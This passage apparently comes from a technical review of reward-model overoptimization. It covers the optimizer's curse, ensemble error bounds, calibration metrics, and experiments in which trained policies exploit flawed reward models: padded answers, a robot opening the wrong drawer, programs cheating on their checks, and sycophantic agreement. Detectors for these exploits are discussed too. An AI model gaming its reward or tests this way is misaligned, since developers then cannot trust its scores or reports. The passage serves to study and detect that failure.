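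This condition is stronger than requiring the scores to be *unbiased*, which means only that responses with a given gold reward receive a score equal to it on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that even when estimates are unbiased, an option chosen for having the highest estimate tends to be worth less than estimated. If three options are all worth exactly 0, and their estimates are independent and unbiased with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 too high on average. This average overestimate rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

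The option with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option. The truly best option's estimate is right on average, and that option is worth at least as much as the chosen one. So on average the chosen option's estimate is at least as high as its true value, and usually higher. This effect, the optimizer's curse, weakens when the options' true values are far apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, put the expected disappointment at 0.54 for options worth −1, 0 and 1, and at 0.07 for options worth −3, 0 and 3.

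The winner's curse can occur even when the score has no systematic flaw. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. After about 20 rounds, the score on those questions exceeded accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. The answers were checked against a fixed key, so errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the gap. Hu and Tang also calculate the bias from accepting only changes that appear to help. If a change truly lowers performance by one standard deviation of the measurement noise, its measured effect is right on average, but when the measured effect is positive and the change is accepted, the measurement is too high by an average of 1.53 standard deviations.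 A confidence filter makes the same kind of selection.

Smith and Winkler propose replacing each estimate with the expected true value given that estimate, which requires assuming a prior distribution of true values. With the last section's gold variance of 3 and error variance of 1, this multiplies every score by 0.75. The best of 16 responses then scores 2.65, its expected gold reward, instead of 3.53. The shrunken scores satisfy the strict condition, while the original scores were only unbiased.

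In *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, Ben-Haim (2019) asks where the probabilities for this remedy would come from. For a reward model, they could come from outside labels on the current policy's outputs, but the next update makes them out of date. Suppose gold reward and error both average zero, and training brings the policy's answers closer together in quality, so that the gold variance falls to 1 while the error variance stays at 1. The correct factor is then 0.5, but the old factor of 0.75 would still put a response that scores 4 at 3 points, though such responses are worth 2 on average.

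Choosing responses by score does not by itself invalidate the correction. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged, so for a given prompt the average gold reward at each score is the same among the selected responses as among all responses. Policy training changes how likely each response is. An update that makes one padded answer more likely also makes similar answers more likely, so padded answers can replace good ones among the responses that score 4. Any update may therefore break the condition, even if it held exactly before.

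### Errors at the very top of the scale

Even for a fixed policy, a calibration check can miss errors among the highest scores, which matter most when n is large. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gold reward of a best-of-n winner depends only on the average gold reward at each rank in the score order, and that the top ranks count for more as n grows. At n = 64, almost half of the winners come from the top 1 per cent of scores. A flaw confined to the top 0.1 per cent can change the result by at most 1.6 per cent of the reward range at n = 16, but by up to 63 per cent at n = 1,000. Finding no problem at n = 16 therefore guarantees very little about the result at a much larger n.

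Gui and colleagues tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt from fixed policies. In 6 of the 65 pairings of reward model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was correct less often than responses overall, and all six were in code generation. With one reward model, Starling-7B, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the share of correct ones by 16.5 percentage points compared with picking at random. On the other four tasks, high scores indicated correctness for every reward model. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their measure of the top ranks at predicting where capping the number of sampled responses would help. These results are fairly encouraging for reward models, but training a policy against one would probably expose more such flaws than drawing 32 samples from a fixed policy.

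### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab work out how much an ensemble can help. They first put the members' scores on a common scale and then split each score into the response's quality, an offset that a member applies to every response to the prompt, and an error that depends on the response. The offset cancels when two responses to one prompt are compared. The error doesn't, and in the simplest case it has two parts:

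error of member j = c + u_j,

where c is the shared error and u_j is specific to that member. If all these parts are independent, an ensemble of J members has

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J,

where disagreement is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. However many members developers add, the variance of the average error never falls below Var(c).

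The same result can be written with the correlation ρ (rho) between the errors of two members and the variance σ² of one member's error:

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J) = σ² / J_eff, with J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

J_eff is the *effective ensemble size*, the number of members with independent errors that would do as well. Four members with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 4 / 2.5 = 1.6. Doubling the ensemble to eight raises this to 1.78, and no number of members gets it past 2. For four members whose errors have variance 1, the formulas give:

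| Correlation between errors | Effective size | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 2.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 1.08 | 0.93 | 0.08 |

In this table, the ensembles that agree most have the least reliable averages. But developers can't infer how reliable an average is from disagreement alone, because they don't know the variance of each member's error. For example, a disagreement of 0.375 fits both four members with error variance 1 and correlation 0.5, whose average has an error variance of 0.625, and four members with error variance 0.5 and no correlation, whose average has an error variance of 0.125.

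### Why internal scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from an ensemble's scores can determine the error its members share. Suppose a function h assigns a number to each response and averages zero over the responses the policy might give to a prompt. Each member's score is the sum of the response's quality and that member's error, so adding h to the quality and subtracting it from every member's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The members' disagreements and anything else computed from the scores also stay the same, but the shared error changes.

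Suppose four reward models all score the padded egg answer 4.0. The answer could be worth 4.0, or it could be worth −1 and all four models overrate it by 5. Both possibilities fit the scores, and only an outside label or an extra assumption about how errors arise can decide between them. Moya and colleagues reached the same conclusion about records of pass/fail training.

### Four reward models and one exploit

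An exploit's effect on a confidence filter depends on how many ensemble members share it. For example, a unanimity rule over four reward models might keep a pair only if all four favour the same response with confidence above 0.95. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example assumes that the four models give identical scores to ordinary responses and that 1 per cent of responses are exploits.

If only one model gives the exploit its bonus of 4, the other three score it as an ordinary response. Each of them passes a pair in the exploit's favour about 1.9 per cent of the time, so the unanimity rule rejects at least 98 per cent of these pairs. Wrong labels in favour of an exploit then make up 1.0 per cent of the kept labels, compared with 1.5 per cent of the discarded pairs when those are labelled by the average score. In this case the filter works as intended, and the claim is false.

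If all four models give the bonus, they agree with one another on every pair and the ensemble behaves like a single model. A filter on the average score falls between the two:

| Models that give the bonus | Kept labels that wrongly favour an exploit, filter on the average score | The same, unanimity rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 12% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 22% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 29% | 29% |

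The unanimity rule protects against any exploit that fails on at least one model, but policy training tends to find the exploits that work on all of them. When a policy is trained on the average score, an exploit that works on all four models raises that score by 4 points, while one that works on a single model raises it by 1.

Exact agreement on ordinary responses is unrealistic, and dropping that assumption can make things worse. Suppose instead that the four models score ordinary responses independently. They then almost never agree confidently about a pair of ordinary responses. If they all share the exploit, about 700 pairs in 100,000 pass the filter in its favour, and almost no other pairs pass. Real ensembles fall between these two extremes because their members recognize many of the same good answers and so agree on many ordinary responses.

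### How the overstatement grows with search

Afrin and Shihab consider K candidate responses to one prompt, from which the ensemble picks the one with the highest average score. They assume that errors are *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that extreme errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with a given variance v. Apart from the offset, the winner's score then exceeds its quality on average by at most

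√(2 × v × ln K).

The chance that one candidate's error exceeds t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t² / 2v). With K candidates, the chance that any error exceeds t is at most K times as large. To keep that chance constant as K grows, t must grow in proportion to the square root of ln K. The expected loss of quality relative to the best available candidate is at most twice the bound.

Increasing the number of candidates from 16 to 256 raises the bound by a factor of only 1.41. The bound is also loose when there are few candidates. For 4 candidates with independent normal errors, it is 1.67 standard deviations, while Hu and Tang give the true average maximum as 1.03. For 16 candidates, the figures are 2.35 and 1.77.

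The formula also shows that searching over more candidates quickly cancels the benefit of an ensemble. An ensemble with effective size J_eff searching over K^(J_eff) candidates has the same bound as one member searching over K. For example, four models with an effective size of 1.6 searching over 84 candidates have the same bound as one model searching over 16. If the four models' errors were independent, they would reach that bound only at 65,536 candidates.

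Afrin and Shihab extend the result to searches in which later candidates depend on earlier scores, provided that errors still average zero and stay light-tailed given all earlier candidates and scores. They warn that repeated policy training can violate this condition by moving the policy to outputs where calibration fails. The guarantee covers a search through a policy's outputs, but not the self-training loop, in which the policy and its reward models keep changing in response to each other.

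### The audit of real reward models

Estimating the error that ensemble members share requires a measure of quality from outside the ensemble, which has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single such measure looks exactly like error shared by all the members. In a simulation where the true variance of the average error was 0.625, one measure with a noise variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while two measures with independent errors gave 0.62. Two such measures are hard to find. Two held-out reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

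Their first audit combined four reward models from three model families and scored responses from two small language models. The ensemble's effective size was about 1.5 for both language models. With 32 candidates, using four reward models instead of one reduced the amount by which the winner's score overstated its quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first language model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. They measured quality with another reward model, whose noise would make the effective size look smaller, so 1.5 may be too low.

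A second audit avoided that problem by checking answers to grade-school mathematics problems exactly. Afrin and Shihab tried all 31 combinations of five reward models. Compared with single models, all five together cut the winner's overstatement by 0.107 and raised the share of correct winners by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Weighted averages, the minimum score, a penalty for disagreement and the best single model did not pick reliably better or worse winners than the plain average. With the plain average and 32 candidates, the winner was correct on 10 per cent of the test problems, though about 37 per cent had a correct answer among the candidates. Only 3 per cent of the answers the language model wrote were correct, so a stronger model might give different results. The ensemble reduced inflated scores much more clearly than it improved choices. Training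 experiments have also found that ensembles help, and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) is an early example.

Afrin and Shihab came closer to the loop in a small trial that trained a policy for three rounds on pairs of its own responses. They labelled the pairs by the ensemble's average score and discarded those with narrow gaps. One version used prompts on which the reward models disagreed, and the other used prompts chosen at random. Across three runs, the disagreement version scored 0.023 higher on a separate reward model, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. Three runs are too few to tell whether disagreement is a useful way to choose training prompts, and the reward models stayed fixed throughout.

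Outside labels can in principle turn the search bound into a certificate, a limit on the overstatement that holds with a stated probability. Afrin and Shihab built one that doesn't assume normally distributed errors and applied it to the mathematics problems, using 80 pairs of responses. The median estimated error variance was only 0.017, but the allowance for having so few pairs was 0.61. In all 855 combinations of ensemble, averaging rule and search length, the resulting limit was as wide as the scoring scale, so the certificate was valid but ruled nothing out. They estimate that a useful certificate would need about 100,000 pairs.

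## Measurements: how well reward models' confidence matches their accuracy

Researchers have mostly measured reward models' calibration on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of responses with known winners. Nobody optimized those responses against the reward model being tested, so a good benchmark result is weak evidence that the model is well calibrated on the outputs of a policy trained to score highly. A few recent studies measure calibration on such outputs, and their results are less reassuring.

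### Expected calibration error

The usual summary of calibration on a dataset is the *expected calibration error*. To compute it, researchers sort the labels into bins by confidence and find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignoring its sign. They then average these differences, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the labels. Suppose a reward model labels 100 pairs:

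| Pairs in the bin | Average confidence | Correct labels | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.60 | 29 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 17 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.064, or 6.4 per cent.

A filter that keeps only high-confidence pairs can be very inaccurate even when the expected calibration error is low, because few pairs pass a strict threshold and they carry little weight in the error. Suppose only 20 of 1,000 pairs exceed a confidence of 0.95, their average confidence is 0.97, and half of their labels are wrong. They add 0.02 × 0.47, or about 0.9 per cent, to the error. If the model is perfectly calibrated on the other 980 pairs, its expected calibration error is below 1 per cent, even though half of the labels the filter keeps are wrong.

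Errors can also cancel within a bin. If a bin holds 90 correct labels and 10 that wrongly favour an exploit, all with a confidence of 0.9, the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy is zero. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example with weather forecasts. A forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain on two kinds of day, but it rains on 20 per cent of the first kind and 40 per cent of the second. If both kinds are equally common, the forecasts look calibrated although they are wrong for each kind.

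### Results on benchmarks

Thies and colleagues also examined reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives the best of several responses the highest score. They measured *top-1 calibration*, which compares the probability that a model gives its first choice with how often that choice is right. The standard extension of the Bradley-Terry formula to several responses gives this probability:

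P(response i is best) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + … + exp(r_n)).

If four responses score 3, 1, 0 and 0, the first has an 81 per cent chance of being the best and an 88 per cent chance of beating the second.

Across models, calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with accuracy, so a developer can't determine a model's calibration from its accuracy ranking alone. Thies and colleagues also prove that calibration on smaller groups of responses, such as pairs, does not imply calibration on the top choices, or vice versa. A good top-1 result therefore doesn't guarantee that the pairwise confidence a filter uses is well calibrated.

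Changing a reward model's design can greatly improve its calibration. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), Bradley-Terry scores are uncalibrated because they express only relative preference, on an unbounded scale. In the paper's alternative, the model gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale. Its confidence that A beats B is then the chance that a rating drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. If A is equally likely to rate 7 or 8, and B is equally likely to rate 6 or 7, A wins 75 per cent of the time and ties otherwise. This design reduced expected calibration error on RewardBench, an older benchmark of response pairs, from 26.72 to 5.18 per cent.

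However, RewardBench is a weak test. The paper leaves it out of one of its accuracy averages because of known data contamination, meaning that models may have seen test material in training. The 32-billion-parameter version of the ordinal model chose correctly on 91 per cent of RewardBench pairs, but on only 64 and 66 per cent of pairs in the two parts of another benchmark, PPE. A model whose confidence matched its accuracy on RewardBench and stayed as high on PPE would be overconfident there by at least 25 percentage points. A fixed rating scale doesn't prevent high confidence either, because training still moves the preferred response towards the top rating and the other towards the bottom. A policy that learned to get top ratings for padded answers would therefore also produce confident labels.

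### Accurate probabilities that comparisons distort

Training on comparisons can make accurate probabilities less accurate. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that predicts which of twelve outcomes will occur when a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past an obstacle. Shi and colleagues ran the simulation under all 80 combinations of friction, control delay and position error, so they knew exactly how often each outcome occurs. On layouts the model had not seen, its estimate of the chance of a hazard was off by only 2.4 percentage points on average.

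They then trained the model on comparisons in which a judge picked whichever of two possible outcomes was closer to what had happened. The judge was always truthful, but Bradley-Terry training moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of the model's probability onto outcomes that never occurred under the given conditions. A training rule that took account of how the judge decides moved at most 1.4 points with the same comparisons. More comparisons did not help Bradley-Terry training, because its loss is lowest at the distorted probabilities.

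Suppose a cube stops at the left or right end of a table, each half of the time, and never in the middle. If the judge compares "left" with "middle", "left" wins when the cube stops on the left and "middle" wins when it stops on the right, because the middle is closer. Each of the three outcomes wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, so Bradley-Terry training gives them equal scores. Reading those scores as probabilities gives the middle a one-third chance, although the cube never stops there.

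In this example the pairwise probabilities are correct, since each option wins half of its comparisons. The result shows that other probabilities derived from the same scores, including top-1 probabilities, can be wrong even when the pairwise ones are right. It isn't evidence that the confidence a filter uses is wrong.

The study is more relevant to the choice of threshold. After comparison training, a limit on hazard probability that had suited the model beforehand made it reject safe pushes, which lowered utility by 3.2 points per decision relative to the training rule that allowed for the judge. Resetting the limit recovered the loss but required the true probabilities. A developer who keeps a confidence threshold fixed while retraining a reward model runs a similar risk. The loss averaged below 1 point in a variant where Shi and colleagues removed four physically impossible outcomes.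 The study covers only one task and one model, which was not a reward model.

### A reward model that passed its accuracy test

Search can find failures that benchmarks miss. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo et al., 2026) shows that highly ranked reward models can score meaningless text above good answers. Failures that make sense to a human observer are harder to notice. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) describes one in robotics and gives the most detailed measurement of a reward model's errors on the outputs of a policy training against it.

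Luo and colleagues' main reward model, Robometer, takes camera images of a robot at work and an instruction, and returns a probability that the robot succeeded. Here the instruction was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They sorted the robot's attempts into successes, *wrong-object failures* (the robot opened the upper drawer instead) and other failures, in most of which it made little progress. The simulator recorded the position of every drawer, so these labels did not depend on the reward model.

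Robometer did well on the usual test, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure (0.5 is no better than guessing). Luo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 on the untrained policy's attempts, but only 0.539 when they compared successes with wrong-object failures alone. In a second study, which started from a policy already trained on learned rewards, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but it was 0.372 for wrong-object failures, meaning Robometer usually scored a wrong-object failure above a success.

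The overall figure hides this because it is a weighted average:

AUROC against all failures = λ × AUROC against wrong-object failures + (1 − λ) × AUROC against other failures,

where λ is the share of wrong-object failures among all failures. It was about 0.17 at the start of the drawer study, and Robometer separated successes from the remaining failures with an AUROC of about 0.91. Even if it had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, its overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76.

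Luo and colleagues then trained the policy against different rewards. They repeated each training several times, and also ran the starting policy and some of the trained ones on a physical robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of results:

| Reward used in training | Success in simulation | Wrong-object failures in simulation | Success on the robot | Wrong-object failures on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
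| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another learned reward model | 23.1% | 25.7% | not run | not run |
| The simulator's own record of the task | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training with either learned reward model raised the success rate, but it raised wrong-object failures by at least as much. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have missed that increase. Training on the simulator's record raised success more and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged, which rules out the task and the training method as the cause.

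Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common because they score well above the other failures, which they replace. When training subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r / β), where r is the attempt's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Robometer gave successes an average of 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all attempts together 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every attempt received exactly its group's average and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17 to 30 per cent of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14 to 23 per cent, close to the measured 27 and 25.

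An exploit can therefore spread by outscoring the bad outputs it replaces, even if good outputs score higher. Across the drawer experiments with a simplified policy, the measured growth in wrong-object failures correlated at 0.80 with how far their average score exceeded the overall average, but at only 0.10 with how well Robometer separated them from successes. With stronger optimization, some of these simplified policies also replaced successes with wrong-object failures, and the success rate fell.

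Luo and colleagues also predicted the outcome of a second task before training on it. The robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a second cube. Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one particular position, whichever cube it was. This bias favoured the wrong cube in one of three arrangements, so they predicted that wrong stacks would become more common only there. With training, wrong stacks rose from 20 to 69 per cent of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

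Robometer's published training recipe uses a confidence threshold, ending an attempt as a success once the predicted probability exceeds 0.6. In the drawer experiments, this threshold accepted 89 per cent of wrong-object failures (the exploit in question) but only 73 per cent of real successes. However, the threshold was applied to single attempts, not pairs, and the comparison leaves out the other failures.

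One difference with pairs is that Robometer would usually pick a wrong-object failure over an ordinary failure by a wide margin. The simulator counts both as failures, so this label isn't strictly wrong, and the earlier claim doesn't include it. But a reward model trained on many such labels would probably learn to prefer opening any drawer to opening none, and that preference spreads the exploit.

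The same calculation gives a check that developers can run before training. They label one batch of the starting policy's attempts, between 120 and 512 in these studies, and compare the average scores of the outcomes. The check was right in all nine studies with full training, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions in advance. They also found a repair that needs no labels. After each attempt, they reset the objects that the instruction did not name, rendered the images again and gave them to the same Robometer. Success on the drawer task then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The repair works because the simulator can put the upper drawer back, and there is no obvious way to do the same to a padded paragraph.

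The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with robot trials on one of them, and the reward models stayed fixed throughout. Still, it weakens the objection that exploits are novel and so should look unfamiliar. The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in one in seven attempts, and training made this mistake more common. A measure of distance from the starting policy's behaviour would therefore probably not have flagged it.

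### Do exploits stand out inside the model?

Other exploits may be unfamiliar enough to detect, even if the score and the confidence don't reveal them. Miao and colleagues found that the exploits GPT-4 identified were far from the starting model's responses in the reward model's internal representation. Their distance measure scales each direction of that representation by how much the starting responses vary along it, and they count a response as an outlier if its distance is significant at the 1 per cent level. The share of outliers stayed low early in training, then rose sharply.

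The signal depends heavily on the reward model, which Miao and colleagues had trained to compress responses to what predicts preference. In an ordinary reward model, they found, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to exploits. *InfoRM* (2024), the conference version of the same work, had already reported this for models without the compression. Even in the compressed representation, a comparison on one language model found that scaled distance separated the two groups clearly, but plain distance and the angle between representations did not. The exploits were also of known kinds, since GPT-4 looked for excessive caution, off-topic answers and repetition. This result therefore doesn't support using a confidence filter on an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

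Developers can also examine the policy's internal states, known as hidden states. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared these states on pairs of responses. In the deeper layers, responses with the same human preference label had more similar states than responses with different labels. Responses with similar states also tended to get similar reward scores. This is a reason to doubt that the states provide an independent check on the reward model, because a signal that follows its scores may also follow its mistakes. These measurements used ordinary preference data, not exploits.

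Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, tested detection on exactly the responses that the score cannot sort out. They trained one language model to exploit a fixed reward model, and a small detector to recognize the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. They then took 500 good responses and 500 exploits, all with a reward above 0.85, and compared the average that each method gave to the two groups:

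| Method | Good responses | Exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, reading the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Detector on internal activations | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Beigi and colleagues chose the two groups to have similar scores, so the first row only confirms that selection. The other rows show that both the text and the activations contained information about exploits that the final score did not reflect.

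High scores were also a poor sign of quality in the plotted samples. Among responses scoring above 0.85, exploits made up 74 of 106 in a test of agreement with users' mistaken objections, 109 of 119 in a test of padded summaries, and 303 of 305 in a test of programs that cheat on their checks. These counts resemble what the claim predicts, but the claim also requires the share of exploits among lower-scoring responses, which they don't include. They also depend on how many exploits the samples contained.

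The detector's success rate depends on the test. In the experiments that used it to reduce rewards during training, its false positive and false negative rates were both between 4 and 9 per cent. Those rates imply an AUROC of at least 0.85, but its average AUROC across the three kinds of exploit was 0.82, so the two results must come from different responses. The 0.82 probably reflects a harder test and is the safer figure to plan with.

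In the worked example where exploits make up 1 per cent of a policy's responses, 29 per cent of the labels above 0.95 confidence wrongly favoured an exploit. A detector with the better error rates would catch 93 per cent of those exploits and wrongly reject 6 per cent of the other winning responses, reducing the share to about 3 per cent.

That benefit shrinks when the policy finds a new kind of exploit. A detector trained on agreement with users worked fairly well on padding, and vice versa, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77. Transfer to or from cheating on programming tests gave an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62, close to guessing. Beigi and colleagues also kept the reward model frozen, and acknowledge that the method may be less suitable when the reward model changes during training. In a self-training loop, the reward model changes every round, and so do the activations that the detector uses.

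## Experiments: optimizing against a known gold reward

Luo and colleagues could count exploits during training because the simulator recorded what the robot did. No such record exists for open-ended text, so since 2022 researchers have mostly used a stronger model in place of human annotators.

### A stronger model in the annotators' place

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses with a smaller policy and, in each pair, labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. After setting aside a tenth of these comparisons for testing, they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against the proxies and scored the outputs with both the proxy and gold models.

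The proxies learn only from the gold model's choices, as an ordinary reward model learns only from annotators' choices. But the researchers can calculate the gold reward of any output with very little compute, so they know each proxy's error on every sample.

The experiment defines quality as the gold model's score, so the gold model's flaws matter only when researchers apply the results to human judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that the design leaves out cases where annotators' choices differ from what people really want. They also warn that reward models may make similar errors. If the gold model and the proxy share an error, the experiment can't detect it, so the measured gap between proxy and gold reward is probably too small.

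### How the gold reward rises and falls

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for an unchanged policy and grows as the policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely wrote. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.8 at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. They wrote d for its square root and fitted one curve to each method of optimization. The first two rows of the table give their results, and the others follow by calculus:

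| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward at distance d | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at which the gain peaks | α / 2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Size of the gain at its peak | α² / 4β | β × the peak distance |
| Distance at which the gain has vanished | 2 × the peak distance | 2.7 × the peak distance |

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at up to 60,000 samples. They note that the reinforcement learning curve probably fails close to d = 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which used GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward, found that the same curve fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

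The curves also indicate when errors accumulate. The proxy reward grows roughly in proportion to d, though Gao and colleagues could not fit it as well as the gold reward. If its slope is s, the gap between proxy and gold reward under best-of-n sampling is (s − α)d + βd². They attribute the first term to noise, which any selection for high scores picks up, and most of the second to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. With invented values of s = 1.3, α = 1 and β = 0.2, the proxy reward at d = 1 is 1.3, of which 0.5 (38 per cent) is error. At d = 3 it is 3.9, of which 2.7 (69 per cent) is error, and the second term accounts for most of the added error.

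Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold rewards peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less, but the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same as for a smaller policy. In this setup, penalizing distance from the starting policy worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold reward at a given distance.

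Every label marked one response as better, even when the gold model rated the two almost equally, and this left the proxies' confidence miscalibrated. Gao and colleagues corrected this afterwards with temperature scaling, which rescaled each proxy's scores to fit the gold model's own probabilities on held-out comparisons. The rescaled proxy reward still diverged from the gold reward, as expected if calibration on ordinary pairs does not carry over to optimized outputs. However, the experiment compared average scores, not confident labels with doubtful ones.

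Gao and colleagues also estimated what fresh labels would be worth. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal stages and train a new proxy on new gold labels before each one. If α and β stay the same and distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k) × (α − β ln(d/k)) = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

New labels from the gold model add an estimated βd ln k to the gold reward. A proxy that labels its own data provides no new information about the gold reward, so this estimate is no reason to expect the same benefit from self-training.

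### What an average implies about a pseudo-label

Gao and colleagues report average rewards at each distance, not the share of exploits among confident labels. These averages can still settle some questions about pseudo-labels.

Best-of-2 sampling picks between two outputs the same way the labelling step of the self-training loop does. If its gold reward is lower than that of a single draw, the winner of a random pair is worse on average than the loser. At large n, the winner's score is so high that pairing it with an ordinary draw gives a score gap wide enough to pass a confidence filter. The resulting label is wrong on average only if the winner's gold reward is below that of an ordinary draw. A drop from the peak gold reward isn't enough, because the winner may still be better than an ordinary draw.

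On the fitted best-of-n curve, the KL divergence has to quadruple after gold reward peaks before the gain vanishes, so a proxy whose gold reward peaks at n = 50 would need about 340,000 draws. Reinforcement learning can lose the gain much sooner. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so a policy whose gold reward peaked after 1,000 steps would return to its starting gold reward after about 2,700. From then on, labels that prefer its responses to stored ones from the starting policy would be wrong on average, and the increase in proxy reward would make them confident. These averages don't show how the proxy ranks two responses from the same late policy, which is the comparison the loop usually makes.

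The gold reward can fall even when the filter works perfectly. An artificial test by Khalaf and colleagues, designed for another purpose, shows how. They had a language model write 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post and scored them with a reward model. To create a flawed proxy, they reversed the order of the best summaries, which made up between 5 and 20 per cent of the total. As n grew, the gold reward of the best-of-n winner rose and then fell.

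Suppose the reversal covers the top 5 per cent and the scores are percentiles. The proxy can then mislabel a pair only if both summaries are in the top group, where scores differ by at most 5 points. The winner's average gold percentile still peaks at about 96.3 near n = 50 and then falls back towards 95. The claim is false here at every n, because all the wrong labels are among the least confident ones.

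### Noisy labels and learned proxies

Khalaf and colleagues also tested proxies that learned their errors from data. They used a public set of 1,000 prompts with 12,600 responses to each, all scored by a gold reward model. They trained small proxies on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, once with clean labels and once with a random 25 per cent reversed to imitate disagreement among annotators. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

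The gold reward sometimes peaked and then fell even with clean labels, and this pattern was more pronounced with noisy labels and with fewer comparisons. In some runs, the gold reward fell as soon as n exceeded 1, which by the best-of-2 argument means the proxy's winners were worse on average than its losers. Such a proxy is bad on ordinary pairs too, so these runs aren't evidence that optimization concentrates errors among the confident labels. In other runs, the gold reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose at large n. The very highest scores in those runs were more trustworthy than those just below them, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts.

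All of these results are averages, but the underlying data would allow a direct count of how often the proxy's confident labels are wrong. One could simulate an optimized policy by taking best-of-n winners, pair them, keep only the proxy's labels above a confidence threshold, and check each against the gold scores.

### A judge with a rubric

The same divergence appears in current training methods that replace the learned reward model with a prompted language model. In rubric-based training, a judge model checks each response against a list of criteria written for the prompt, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific rubrics with a cheap judge. Every 20 steps, they graded responses to a separate set of prompts with both the training judge and a stronger model from another developer,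 which cost 20 times as much per word processed. The stronger model's grades were the gold reward.

In the main medical run, with an 8-billion-parameter policy, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between the two scores widened from 29 to 44 points. In the science run, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

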